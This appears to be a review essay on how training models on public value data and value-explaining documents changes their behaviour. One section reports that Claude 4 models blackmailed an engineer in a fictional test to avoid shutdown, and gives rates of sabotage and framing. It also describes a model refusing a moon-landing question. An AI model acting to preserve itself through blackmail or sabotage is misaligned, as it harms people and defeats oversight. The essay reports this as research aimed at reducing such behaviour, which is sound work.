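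The positions also differ on who may overrule him. Suppose he thinks it over, reads about the risks and says he would rather smoke and enjoy it. His words and choices now agree, so a developer could learn the same thing from either. Under Tan and colleagues' approach, the assistant would still have to be honest with him, but the decision would probably be his. Only a defender of the idealised self might say he is wrong about what he wants. Anyone alarmed by that answer has a reason to let people's considered judgments limit how far an AI system may correct them.

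Both what people say and what they do are less reliable evidence of their values when the AI system influences them. An advertiser who pressures people into buying a product can take the purchases as proof that they like it, and a chatbot can talk people into the opinions they later state. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so we can't tell whether a system respects people or has shaped what they want just because it satisfies the preferences they express.

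A partial remedy is to keep dated records of what people say and choose before they start using a system, and to ask about any later change. If the smoker stopped wanting to quit after three months of talking to a chatbot that sells cigarettes, neither his new statement nor his new purchases should count for much.

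## What does better value data change in the trained model?

Value data, whether it comes from what people say or what they choose, matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The cleanest way to test this is to train two models that differ only in their value data. Huang and colleagues did this with the constitution from the Polis exercise.

### One recipe, two constitutions

Collective Constitutional AI trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds and the human feedback on helpfulness. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it focused more on encouraging good behaviour than on discouraging bad behaviour.

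| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harm, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo scores turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into a rating, as in chess. The 22-point gap in the last row is hard to interpret because the paper labels the score harmlessness in its text and harmfulness in its table, so the higher-scoring model could be the safer or the more harmful one. The paper then interprets the gap as showing that people found Anthropic's version slightly more helpful. Either way, the gap is small, because 22 Elo points correspond to winning about 53% of comparisons.

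The clearest difference was on BBQ, which measures social bias by whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question gives too little context to answer. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, which include age, religion and disability. The drop was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle about accessibility may explain it. A general reluctance to take sides could also explain much of the improvement, since the unbiased answer to these questions is that there isn't enough information to tell.

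The public model showed that reluctance on political questions too. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, and Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often. That needn't be a failure, even though the model's principles came from a representative sample of Americans, because people can hold firm political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

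Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether either model follows its constitution. They did find suggestive examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence shows it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers, who had read both constitutions, wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so the examples can't show how often the models differ. The researchers also trained only one model per constitution. A second pair trained with different seeds would show how much of the gap in bias was luck.

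Tests of adherence have appeared since then. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes one that uses prompts written to test specific clauses of the Model Spec and checks whether each reply complies.

The moral graph needs a similar comparison. *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post about the method, argues that developers can audit an explicit record of values and trace unwanted behaviour to particular contexts. That is a good reason to try the method, but the evidence from Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) was about the participants and the graph. In their Ritalin example, GPT-4 used the cards without being trained on them. It is still unclear whether a model trained on a moral graph would behave better than one trained on the public's principles.

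### OpenAI asks the public about its Model Spec

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI used public input to revise its rules instead of training a separate model. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their choices, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer. Seeing actual replies made the task more concrete than voting on general principles.

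GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement may be due as much to GPT-5 as to the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants nearly as often without reading the rules. OpenAI could check by having it rank the replies again with no rules, or with opposite rules.

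The team tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as how people wanted a chatbot to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the second method would be hard to scale up.

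OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that one change clarified the rules on political content aimed at a broad audience. OpenAI deferred proposals on tailored political content and on erotica, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). There are reasons not to follow public opinion on tailored political content, since people who judge one reply at a time don't see the risk of targeted persuasion on a huge scale. But OpenAI didn't ask participants about the final wording, and a change to the rules doesn't show how the models changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists the exercise among the public feedback efforts the company is investing in.

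### Does cleaning the data help?

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' criteria into a separate dataset. They used language models to remove criteria that were vague, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side", which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They then made a shorter version by merging repeats and keeping up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

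To test both versions, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Rankings based on the long lists matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs of replies, and rankings based on the short lists matched it for 76%. Merging repeats and dropping conflicts therefore barely affected how well the lists predicted the crowd's average ranking, but it did remove information about disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the short list leaves out both one person's request for relevant Islamic context and another's request for no religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

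Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score existing models, so their results don't show how either version would affect a model trained on it. The work on inconsistent annotators and the "Describe Paris" test didn't involve training a chatbot either. The toxicity study did measure trained models, and the strictest filter gave the worst results.

### Steering a model with a values questionnaire

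A developer can also give a model one person's stated values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used 152 Americans' questionnaire scores for 19 basic values. For each request for advice, a language model rated the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplied this rating by how far the person's score for that value was above or below their own average, then chose the two values with the highest products.

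Suppose a parent scores independence 1.2 points above her average and tradition 0.5 points above it. If a question's relevance is 1 for tradition and 0.5 for independence, multiplying each difference by its relevance gives 0.5 for tradition and 0.6 for independence, so independence still ranks first.

The table shows how closely the values expressed in a small model's advice matched the person's own ranking.

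| What the model received | Rank correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| The most relevant values | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 |

Choosing the relevant values helped more than listing all of them, and demographics didn't help. But a language model judged which values the advice expressed, and human readers noticed a smaller change. They rated the target values only 0.19 points stronger on a six-point scale when the model was given the relevant values. They didn't rate the values in the fine-tuned model's advice. The method also worked least well for people who care most about power and achievement, perhaps because the model's defaults favour caution and concern for others.

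Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose to measure how well the advice matched people's values, not whether people liked it. In PRISM, the importance people gave an attribute barely predicted what they rewarded, so a parent might still prefer advice that fits her questionnaire answers less well.

Steering one value can also shift others. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, used example prompts to push four models towards or away from particular values, then measured how strongly changes in different values went together. Their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. If the formula leaves out each value's correlation with itself, the typical correlation between changes in two values was only about 0.03 to 0.05. Some prompts also backfired. GPT-4o mini valued stimulation more each time the researchers tried to make it value stimulation less.

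### Do models act on the values they state?

A model that learns from people's statements might learn to repeat them but not to act on them. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for such a gap by comparing how often a model endorsed a principle, across ten wordings of a general question, with how often it followed that principle in specific choices. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model with that gap might endorse a principle nine times out of ten but follow it about half the time.

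Some of these gaps aren't contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while the matching specific question has the model play a character and choose whom it likes. A model can answer the first accurately and still choose differently in the second. Another item asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, then makes the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option. Random variation also inflates the average gap, because the calculation ignores the direction of each difference.

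A model that picks A or B is still only stating a choice. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models booking tools and requests from enthusiastic travellers. In Seville, for example, the agent could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. Booking at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 19% of the time.

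The researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so an agent that booked the bullfight may have been giving the traveller what they seemed to want. When the agent's instructions described a travel company that cares about animals, without saying what to book, the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models evidently knew which options harmed animals but usually didn't use that knowledge unless the instructions made it relevant.

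The models were also inconsistent across similar cases. They avoided harm in 83% of bookings when the harmful option was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but in only 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. They chose harmless options more often when the activity's effects on animals had received more publicity, which suggests that they had learned about particular controversies more than a general principle. Brazilek and colleagues didn't report what the models say about these activities, so we can't tell from this test how far the models' actions depart from their statements. Asking each model to judge the activities before booking would allow that comparison.

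### From chat to agents

Training data can help explain why a model that gives good answers in a chat behaves badly as an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the data meant to make those models helpful and harmless consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The paper concluded that this data did not adequately cover agentic settings, and that the models fell back on patterns from pre-training, including stories about dangerous AI.

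They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with replies that explain the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
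| More of these explained replies | 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row shows that some chat data does carry over to agents. These conversations involved no tools, and the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. Unlike the ordinary chats that had carried over poorly, these explained why one course of action was better.

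This experiment also gives unusually direct evidence on data quality. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra data. But Claude wrote this data from principles chosen by Anthropic, so the result doesn't show that cleaning the public's judgments would help as much.

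Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught models the contents of the constitution better than chats with the same information did. Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, but more training could improve both recall and behavior, and a model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

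Documents can even determine which value a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by American culture. They then trained both copies on identical chats that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

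The cheese chats are consistent with several values, as is a choice between the two homework replies. The experiment is therefore the best support so far for collecting reasons along with choices.

Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in tests of agents. Training on documents and then on examples cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, far more than either kind of data did alone. They also compared extending a short list of rules by explaining the values behind them with extending it by adding more detailed rules. Both helped, but models given explanations were less likely to misuse a rule to justify harm. In one model, such misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

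OpenAI got a less encouraging result. Its researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that make good choices. After further training on mathematics and coding, the model did no better on agent tests than one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs or one trained on neither kind. The documents didn't explain the model's own principles, and no safety training followed them. The lack of safety training may explain part of the difference, since the documents in Li and colleagues' study did much less without examples. It can't easily explain all of it, because the stories in Kutasov and colleagues' study helped even when only general chats followed.

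### How many human labels does a capable model need?

Since models can already predict many common moral judgments, developers may need fewer new labels from people. Alizadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on labels the models had produced without human help. On the Norm Bank, three of the four models did slightly better with their own labels than with human ones. On ETHICS, their own labels worked about as well as human ones on most tasks.

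The same labelling method also reduced bias. When judging whether various groups have rights such as owning property, models trained on its labels were wrong in 4% of cases, compared with 10% for ordinary chat versions of the models. Some of these errors may have been accurate descriptions of the world, however, because all the models made far fewer errors when judging what rights people should have.

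Models labeled least accurately when judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. Two of the smaller models reached only 60% on these questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Human labels were still the standard for every score. Both datasets also draw on public material older than the models, so the models may have been trained on some of the answers.

The other experiments partly support the case for fewer labels. The travel agents needed only a hint to protect animals, and Claude wrote its own ethical advice once it had a constitution to follow. But people still had to decide what to put in the hint and the constitution. They also have to settle questions like those on which OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Model Spec, where a model could answer consistently either way.

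A developer with money for 10,000 judgments could train two models to test whether people's input matters more on everyday cases or contested ones. One model would learn from 10,000 labels on everyday cases, and the other from ten people's answers and reasons on each of 1,000 contested cases. New participants could then judge both models' advice on contested questions, and the developer could check whether each model follows its own advice when using tools to complete a task.
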